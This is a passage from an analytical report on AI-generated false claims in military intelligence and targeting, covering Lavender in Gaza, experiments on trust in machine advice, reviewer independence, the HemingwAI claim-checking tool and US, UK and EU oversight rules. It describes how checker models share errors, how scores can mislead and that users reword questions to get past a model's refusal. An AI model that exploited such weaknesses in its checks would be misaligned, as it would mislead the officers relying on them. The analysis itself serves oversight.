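The Israeli military rejects this account and says that analysts must verify each target independently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing a later Washington Post investigation, write in a footnote that the claim about seconds was "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had accepted. An article in the NZ Herald describes a slower procedure for software that locates tunnels and rockets, in which an intelligence analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer then adds it to the list of targets. The article describes this procedure before it discusses Lavender, so it doesn't establish that analysts checked Lavender's recommendations the same way.

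The two sides may disagree less than it seems. Commanders could have decided that one error in ten was acceptable and then expected officers to approve targets quickly. In that case, the officers were fast because they were following policy, and they may not have trusted Lavender any more than they were supposed to. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in a similar position. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up to the investigation, also puts much of the responsibility on senior commanders. Training officers to be more sceptical won't help if their orders are to approve.

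The length of a review is also weak evidence of automation bias on its own. A person can compare an aircraft's tail with a diagram in ten seconds, but can't find out in twenty whether a man belongs to a militant group unless someone else has already done the work. The investigation's sources said they used the time mainly to check that the target was male. If so, the review could have caught only one kind of error, however much the officers distrusted the system.

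The Israeli experiments and the reports from Gaza can both be right, partly because the aversion in the experiments is relative. If soldiers approve 95% of strikes recommended by a human and 90% of those recommended by a machine, they show aversion to the machine but still approve nearly all of its recommendations. The participants may also have known about the Lavender controversy, and another commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether they behaved differently because researchers were watching.

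The most important difference between the experiments and real operations is probably the consequences of rejecting a strike. A participant in an experiment who rejects one moves on to the next question. In Gaza, a source told +972, "We were constantly being pressured: bring us more targets", according to The Conversation. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the military's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy. None of the experiments included quotas, angry superiors or prolonged lack of sleep. The aircraft task did have a time limit, and Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. That effect is small, but those rounds lasted a few seconds and no lives were at stake.

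The experiments are probably a fair guide to how a rested officer reacts to a machine's advice when nobody is pressing for an answer, but a poor one to what the same officer does in the third month of a war. Anonymous accounts from a war describe behaviour under wartime conditions but can't show how common it was.

### Almost nobody has tested a written report

The military experiments tell us even less about language models, because nearly all of them used a simpler kind of output.

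| Study | Participants | What the machine gave them | Did the study compare true with false output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft task, 2022 | About 9,000 adults | "Friendly" or "enemy" | Partly |
| Aircraft task, 2025 | 236 cadets | "Friendly" or "enemy" | Yes |
| Israeli targeting | 2,015 military personnel | Targeting recommendations, some with explanations | No, it compared machine with human sources |
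| Australian clips | 81 trainee officers | Labels on a video | Yes |
| Nuclear crises | 113 people, mostly without expertise | A risk assessment with a recommendation | It compared a false warning with no assessment |
| War colleges | Senior officers | No output, only descriptions of systems | No |

Only the nuclear study gave people a false assessment that supposedly came from a language model, and most of those people had no relevant expertise. The error was overreach, as defined earlier, and it was unusually easy to check because the evidence for the system's alarming conclusion was on the same screen. No officer in these studies read a report containing an invented fact, such as a cargo that no manifest listed.

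These results could overstate or understate the risk from such a report. They may overstate it because an analyst may have hours to check a claim, while the cadets had seconds. But a single word such as "enemy" is also less persuasive than a paragraph of reasons, so the risk could be greater than the results suggest. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a one-line hint misled far fewer students than a conversation did. The cadets who weren't swayed by the word "enemy" might have done worse if a model had explained why the tail looked wrong.

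The aircraft task also could not detect errors of omission, such as the one staff may have made before the strike on the school in Minab. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that participants could reconsider their answer only after receiving advice.

A more basic difference is that participants in the experiments that offered AI advice knew when it came from an AI, whereas the officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship did not. The finding that soldiers are wary of machines is therefore reassuring only when they know a machine was involved. A language model's claim presented under an analyst's name could even benefit from the extra trust that the Israeli participants gave to human intelligence officers.

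### An experiment that could settle more

A better test would use serving intelligence analysts and staff officers and run for several days inside a military exercise, with night shifts, other work and a commander who wants answers. The participants would read reports that a current language model had drafted from a file of intercepts, pictures and older reports. The researchers would know which statements the file supported. They would add some false statements, including invented details and overstated conclusions, and remove an important message from some of the drafted reports.

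Every report would exist in three versions with identical text, attributed to a language model, a human analyst, or nobody. Some readers would have the underlying file and others would not, as often happens in practice. Another group would work from the file alone, to measure how many mistakes officers make without a report.

The main result would be the share of true claims that readers accept minus the share of false claims they accept. Suppose readers accept 95% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones when the reports carry an analyst's name, a difference of 35 percentage points. If they accept 85% and 50% under the model's name, the difference is still 35 points, so they are more cautious but no better at telling true claims from false ones. If they accept 95% and 75%, they trust the model too much. If the name makes no difference, the problem is trust in well-written reports, not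 automation bias.

The researchers should also make errors rare, because people check less when a tool is usually right. An experiment in which half of the advice is false (as in the aircraft task and the Australian clips) may make participants unusually alert. But if errors are rare, officers must read many reports. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of false claims accepted, the researchers would need about 300 false claims in each group. If one report in 50 contains a false claim, each group would have to read 15,000 reports, or 150 for each of 100 officers. The real number would be somewhat higher, because each officer's answers tend to be similar.

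That would be hard to do in a survey but easier in a multi-day exercise, where staffs read many reports anyway. The researchers could also test civilians with the same kinds of error in everyday documents, such as insurance policies and medical leaflets. If the officers caught no more errors than the civilians, their training would not be much of a safeguard against a language model's errors.

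## When people and software catch a false claim

Having a human make the final decision is only a partial safeguard against hallucination in a headquarters. People called off the boarding of the Chinese ship and recognised the false nuclear alarms in time, but people also got the boarding teams ready and approved the target list that included the school in Minab. A common reply to worries about hallucination is that a human always decides, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this belief is why policymakers have given decision-support systems so little attention. An officer with the right to reject a false claim still has to find out that it is false. If the officer has only the model's sentence to go on, any rejection has to rest on a hunch because there is nothing to check the claim against.

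### How much a second reviewer adds

A check is independent if its mistakes don't depend on the mistakes of what it checks. Suppose an editor reviews every report before release, and a duty officer reviews it again before anyone acts on it. Each, working alone, misses 10% of false claims. The share of false claims that gets past both is 10% multiplied by the share of the editor's misses that the duty officer also misses.

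| How the duty officer works | Share of the editor's misses that the officer also misses | False claims that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Uses separate evidence, so the misses are independent | 10% | 1% |
| Uses some of the same evidence | 50% | 5% |
| Repeats the editor's verdict | 100% | 10% |

The duty officer catches 90% of false claims in all three cases, so testing each reviewer alone would not show how the cases differ. To measure the difference, the headquarters would have to plant false claims and count how many got past both reviewers.

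Adding reviewers is a poor substitute for independence. If the first reviewer misses 10% of false claims and each new one misses half of what everyone before them missed, the share that gets through is 5% with two reviewers, 2.5% with three, 1.25% with four and about 0.6% with five. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% would let through 1%, so it would take five reviewers with overlapping misses to do better.

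Even the 1% is a best case, because some false claims are hard for anyone to catch. A good forgery may fool both the editor and the officer, even if they work separately. A different person is also not necessarily an independent check. Comparing yesterday's summary with a new drone picture is probably a better check than having a colleague in another building reread the summary.

A commander who reads only the finished report is close to the situation in the bottom row of the table. Any false claim that reaches the commander has already looked plausible to the editor and the duty officer, who had more evidence.

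Extra checks can also reject more true claims. If either reviewer can reject a claim, and each independently rejects 5% of the true ones by mistake, the staff will lose nearly 10% of its true claims. That loss is acceptable before sinking a ship, but too high for warnings of an attack. A staff could therefore alert the troops if either reviewer accepts a warning, but require both to accept a claim before anyone fires.

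### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs at least five things to have a good chance of catching a model's false claim:

- The original sources, such as the recording of a call or a satellite picture with its date. A reviewer who gets only the model's summary of the sources is checking the model against itself.
- Time. If it takes ten minutes to check one claim against a recording, 300 claims a day would take 50 hours.
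- Skill in the language or the type of imagery, and some knowledge of how models go wrong.
- Authority to stop the action. A captain who finds the mistake but has to persuade a general that it matters may lose the argument, or lose an hour.
- Knowledge that a model was used. It tells the reviewer that a precise detail may have nothing behind it.

Most of these are useless without the others. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site in Minab had changed. The analyst had the picture and the skill to read it, but no way to correct the target list.

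CSET recommends exams for anyone who operates decision-support software in lethal operations, and regular certification for the units that use it. It also recommends that each unit have a responsible-AI officer who records mistakes by the software and its users, as the services already do for accidents. These records would be valuable even if they did not directly prevent mistakes, because outsiders have no figures on how many false claims get into reports, and the military may not either.

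Rosen and Anderson-Samways go further and want a person to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage. This could be practical even on a day when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Half an hour on each of 1,000 targets is 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. In the Army's exercises, about 20 people with Maven did work that had once needed more than 2,000. If Maven saves anything like that much labor in a real war, the military could have 63 people check sources and still keep nearly all of the saving. The harder part would be finding 63 people with the right skills and clearances.

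### One sentence under the intelligence standards

US intelligence agencies have had written standards for this kind of review since long before chatbots. The standards grew out of the agencies' mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 covers how analysts should reason and express doubt, and Directive 206, also from 2015, covers how they should cite sources.

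Suppose a model has two documents. One is a transcript of a radio call in which an enemy officer tells a brigade's fuel convoy to wait at a bridge until dark. The other is a year-old report that the brigade refuelled before its last attack. The model writes, "Intercepts confirm that 14 fuel trucks are at the bridge and that the brigade will attack at dawn."

| Words in the sentence | Requirement | What a reviewer would find |
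|---|---|---|
| "Intercepts confirm" | Describe how good the sources are (203) | There is one intercept, and the speaker may have known that others were listening |
| "14 fuel trucks" | Cite a source for important information (206) | Neither document gives a number |
| "are at the bridge" | Separate information from judgement (203) | The officer ordered the convoy to wait there, but nobody has seen it |
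| "will attack" | Express uncertainty (203) | The evidence supports a possibility at most |
| "at dawn" | Cite a source (206) | Neither document mentions a time of attack |
| The whole sentence | Consider alternatives (203) | A brigade about to withdraw also needs fuel |

Directive 203 assigns a numerical range to each of its terms for likelihood, such as 55% to 80% for "likely". An analyst who had to choose one of these terms would have to consider how likely an attack was, a step they could skip by writing that it "will" happen.

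After the review, the sentence might become: "In one intercepted call, an enemy officer told a fuel convoy to wait at a bridge until dark. The officer may have expected us to hear this. The brigade could be preparing to attack or to withdraw." This is less exciting than the original but more useful, because a commander can see why it makes sense to send a drone to look at the bridge.

A reviewer who applied the standards and opened both documents would therefore catch every fault in this sentence. A reviewer who only checked for citations and words such as "likely" would catch far fewer, because a model can add those to a made-up sentence and can also invent a paragraph on alternative explanations.

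The standards are also harder to apply consistently than the table suggests. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had 15 raters score 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems, using criteria based on Directive 203. Individual raters' scores were unreliable even after training, but averages across several raters were reliable. The researchers recommended using at least three raters, which is practical for a national estimate but probably not for a report about one convoy.

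The directives also apply only to analytic products, and a translated intercept or an entry on a target list may not count as one. Reviewing the text won't reveal what the model left out, such as a later call cancelling the move.

### What software can check

Software can check every claim in a report, which people seldom have time to do. The simplest method is to have the model link each claim to the passage it came from. A program can then confirm that the document exists and that any quoted words appear in it, which should catch nearly all invented documents and quotations.

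A citation to a real document that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than a citation to a document that doesn't exist. If the model cites the radio transcript for "14 fuel trucks", the link opens a genuine transcript, but the transcript contains no number. Liu, Zhang and Liang examined four early AI search tools in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) and found that about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. Only about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations. The answers people found most fluent and useful tended to have the worst citations. Today's models are much better, so these rates are out of date, but models still make this kind of error.

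Abstention, in which the model declines to answer, keeps a false claim from appearing at all. It fails when the model is confidently wrong, and also when the model declines a question that the files could have answered. An officer who asked about a convoy may then take "no information" to mean there is no convoy. Users can also get around abstention by rewording a question until the model answers.

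A second model can check the first model's work quickly and cheaply. It will catch many errors, but the check is often less independent than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A headquarters that replaces both its models with more accurate ones may therefore get fewer errors but a less independent check.

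The checking model should at least receive the original documents and not the other model's reasoning, which might bias its check. Even then, a false document planted by the enemy can mislead both models.

#### Scoring a report claim by claim

*HemingwAI* (Adams and Banerjee, 2026) is the most detailed public account of hallucination-scoring software for the US military. Adams and Banerjee work for ASRC Federal, the contractor that developed the software. The software, also called HemingwAI, splits a model's answer into separate claims, searches a collection of reference documents for passages about each one, and classifies the claim as supported by the passages, contradicted by them or neither. It then shows the user the answer with the claims marked in colour.

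In a live demonstration, the language model expanded the abbreviation PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI marked this as a contradiction and linked to the paragraph in an Army manual that gives the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements". An earlier version found the right manual but left users to search several hundred pages for the passage. Linking to the exact paragraph probably matters a lot, since a reviewer can check many more claims in an hour if each takes seconds.

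Adams and Banerjee tested the software on HaluBench, a public set of about 15,000 questions with answers that people have marked as hallucinated or not. The software was 11% to 21% better at telling the two apart than Llama 3.2 was by itself. They used random samples of 100 questions, which are small enough that chance alone can move an accuracy score of 70% by about nine points in either direction. The software consistently did better, so some of the gain is probably real, but Llama 3.2 is a small model and old by 2026 standards, so it is easy to outperform.

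Overall accuracy matters less to an officer than the share of false claims that the software marks as supported, because a busy reader won't check those claims. The paper doesn't report that share. The company's own experts tried the software on Army manuals and found that it agreed well with their judgement, but the paper gives no figures for this or for its claim that the software reduces analysts' workload.

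The confidence score is the share of an answer's claims that the software could verify, which is easy to mistake for the chance that the answer is true. In one example, the software could verify 18 of 22 claims, so it gave the answer a score of 81.8%. A report with 21 correct statements about a convoy's route and vehicles, and one invented statement that the convoy was carrying chemical weapons, would score 95.5%. Adding another 22 correct but trivial statements would raise the score to 97.7% without making the report any safer to act on.

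A better display would put the unsupported claims at the top and show whether the recommended action depends on any of them. The colour coding already does some of this, but a commander is more likely to receive the number than the marked-up text.

Army manuals are also an unusually easy case because the Army decides what terms such as PIR mean, so its manuals are right about them. An intelligence file can be wrong, and if it lists a school as a naval base, the claim "the site is a naval base" still gets a perfect score.

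HemingwAI also uses a small language model to rate answers for completeness. In principle this could catch a missing message, which the other checks can't. The paper has no test of how well the completeness rating works.

These tools are probably most useful for deciding which claims people should check. The staff could have a person check every claim the software flags, along with a random sample of those it passes. If people check 300 passed claims and find no false ones, they can be about 95% sure that fewer than 1% of passed claims are false. That estimate requires a random sample, and it gives little information about a deception that the enemy is saving for later.

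### The rules in the United States

The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets with varying degrees of independence. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks plans. They want the department to extend the directive and to name one person as accountable for each attack that relies on such software.

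The Pentagon doesn't appear to have a single standard for verifying what a language model writes, either. Congress ordered a standard framework for assessing AI models in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe it as still to come. The framework would assess models before use, and a model that passes can still make false claims once it is deployed.

An earlier rule addressed the problem more directly. In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in national security. The accompanying framework banned agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless readers were warned. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, according to IANS. The officers preparing to board the Chinese ship could have learned from such a warning what they found out only at the last minute. However, an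 analyst who edits a chatbot's answer could argue that the result isn't based solely on AI. A better rule would require a label on each claim that came from a model, even if someone edited it afterwards.

The fullest public account of how the Pentagon oversees AI is *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The department's AI office, CDAO, must both speed up the use of AI and oversee Responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible-AI positions as of February 2026. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of GAO's findings, says the office was unlikely to fill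 the rest while it reorganised.

The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The council still has no charter, and GAO warned that the council could stop meeting again. By April 2026, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

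Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February, or 126 for each of the three filled positions. The military services and agencies have their own responsible-AI staff, so this ratio somewhat overstates the problem. Even ten people in a policy office would not be reading intelligence reports, but their job includes the tools and guidance that reviewers elsewhere would use, so the shortage matters indirectly. For example, a Marine Corps respondent to GAO's survey complained that the responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where an analyst would need them.

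GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's responsible-AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Without monitoring, the department can't know how often a system's output is wrong. Ten cases are too few to generalise from, as GAO warns, and not all of them involved language models.

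The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but its record on similar advice is not encouraging. In November 2024 the department's inspector general found that CDAO was overdue in producing an AI policy and that other offices were confused about its role. As of September 2025, the department had still not carried out GAO's recommendation to set a timeline for working out who belongs to its AI workforce.

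Independent testers have lost staff too. The Pentagon's operational test office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Hegseth ordered its civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, starting in May 2025, and expected the changes to save $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office mostly tests hardware, but it is one of the few in the department whose staff don't answer to the people who bought the system.

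#### The senators' letter

In September 2026 three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate the strike in Minab and the planned boarding of the Chinese ship, and to find out whether other serious failures had happened that the public didn't know about. They also wanted more of the findings published.

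They wrote that good standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No review can achieve this, though the goal is understandable. If a report contains 20 claims and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being false after review, about 2% of reports will contain a false claim. Human analysts don't meet that standard either. It would be more practical to require every claim to have a source that someone has opened, and to require the agencies to publish how often the review fails.

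Hegseth and Clayton had not replied publicly by early December. The request about unknown cases is the most important part of the letter, because the two incidents the letter names became public only through leaks and a very visible disaster.

In late October, the senior minority members of two House committees asked for a closed briefing on AI in military operations, according to *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026). They wanted it to cover, among other things, the rules for keeping AI-related documents. If the military deletes the conversation between an analyst and a chatbot, an investigator may never learn whether the model or the analyst invented a claim.

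### Rules in Britain and the European Union

Britain's defence ministry has a broader rule than Directive 3000.09. Its Joint Service Publication 936, from November 2024, covers AI across defence, not just in weapons, so it should apply to a language model that drafts reports. It also makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want something similar for the United States, although making an officer responsible for a whole organisation's AI is very different from making someone check a particular claim.

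The European Union's AI Act comes much closer to the independent checks that the arithmetic assumes. When software identifies a person from a distance, for example by their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two people with suitable training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Police and border authorities are exempt where the requirement is considered disproportionate under the law. The rule doesn't guarantee independent evidence, so two officers who look at the same blurred picture may still make the same mistake.

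The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore doesn't require an army that uses face recognition to find a target to have two people confirm a match, though it may require this of a company that uses similar software. Some of Europe's most specific rules on checking AI output thus don't cover the uses in which a false match could be most deadly. Governments wanted to keep control of their own defence, and the laws of war still apply.

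### The case for moving fast

People who want the military to adopt AI quickly argue that waiting is also dangerous, because an enemy with faster analysis may strike first and a warning is useless if nobody has time to read it. CDAO describes its approach as "shattering bureaucratic inertia" and "taking calculated risks". Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) quotes the Pentagon as saying that it is putting commercial models on its classified networks to "streamline data synthesis, elevate situational understanding, and augment warfighter decision-making".

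Some officials say they have already seen the benefits. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, and AI has greatly reduced the time needed to write them, according to remarks by the Pentagon's technology chief that Fortune reported. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, told a short-staffed team to write one with GenAI.mil. He said the team came back a week later and called the result "the best report we’ve written in the past five years", according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*.

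Nobody outside Glassman's team can check the report's facts, because Glassman didn't identify it. The team may well have produced a good report, but a team is a poor judge of its own work. Reports to Congress are also a fairly safe place to start, since their readers usually have weeks to question a number.

The argument is strongest when nobody would otherwise do the work. If a headquarters collects 10,000 intercepts a night and its analysts can read 500, a model that reads the rest and picks out 50 for a person to look at could find an attack order that would otherwise have gone unread. A false alarm would take up a few minutes of the analyst's time. The argument is much weaker when the model's own sentence goes into the report, because the time saved may be time someone would have spent reading the source.

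To decide whether a faster system is worth its errors, a commander needs to know how often it makes false claims and how many of them reviewers miss. The offices that could measure this are short of staff, and Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release.

Checking AI systems doesn't always slow their adoption. The Pentagon's 2022 plan argued that officers would adopt AI faster if they had good reason to trust it. This seems right, since a commander who already knows a system's error rate doesn't have to investigate it from scratch during a crisis. The Pentagon could let staff use a new model for travel forms on the day it comes out, but keep it away from target lists until testers have planted false claims in its reports and counted how many the reviewers miss.
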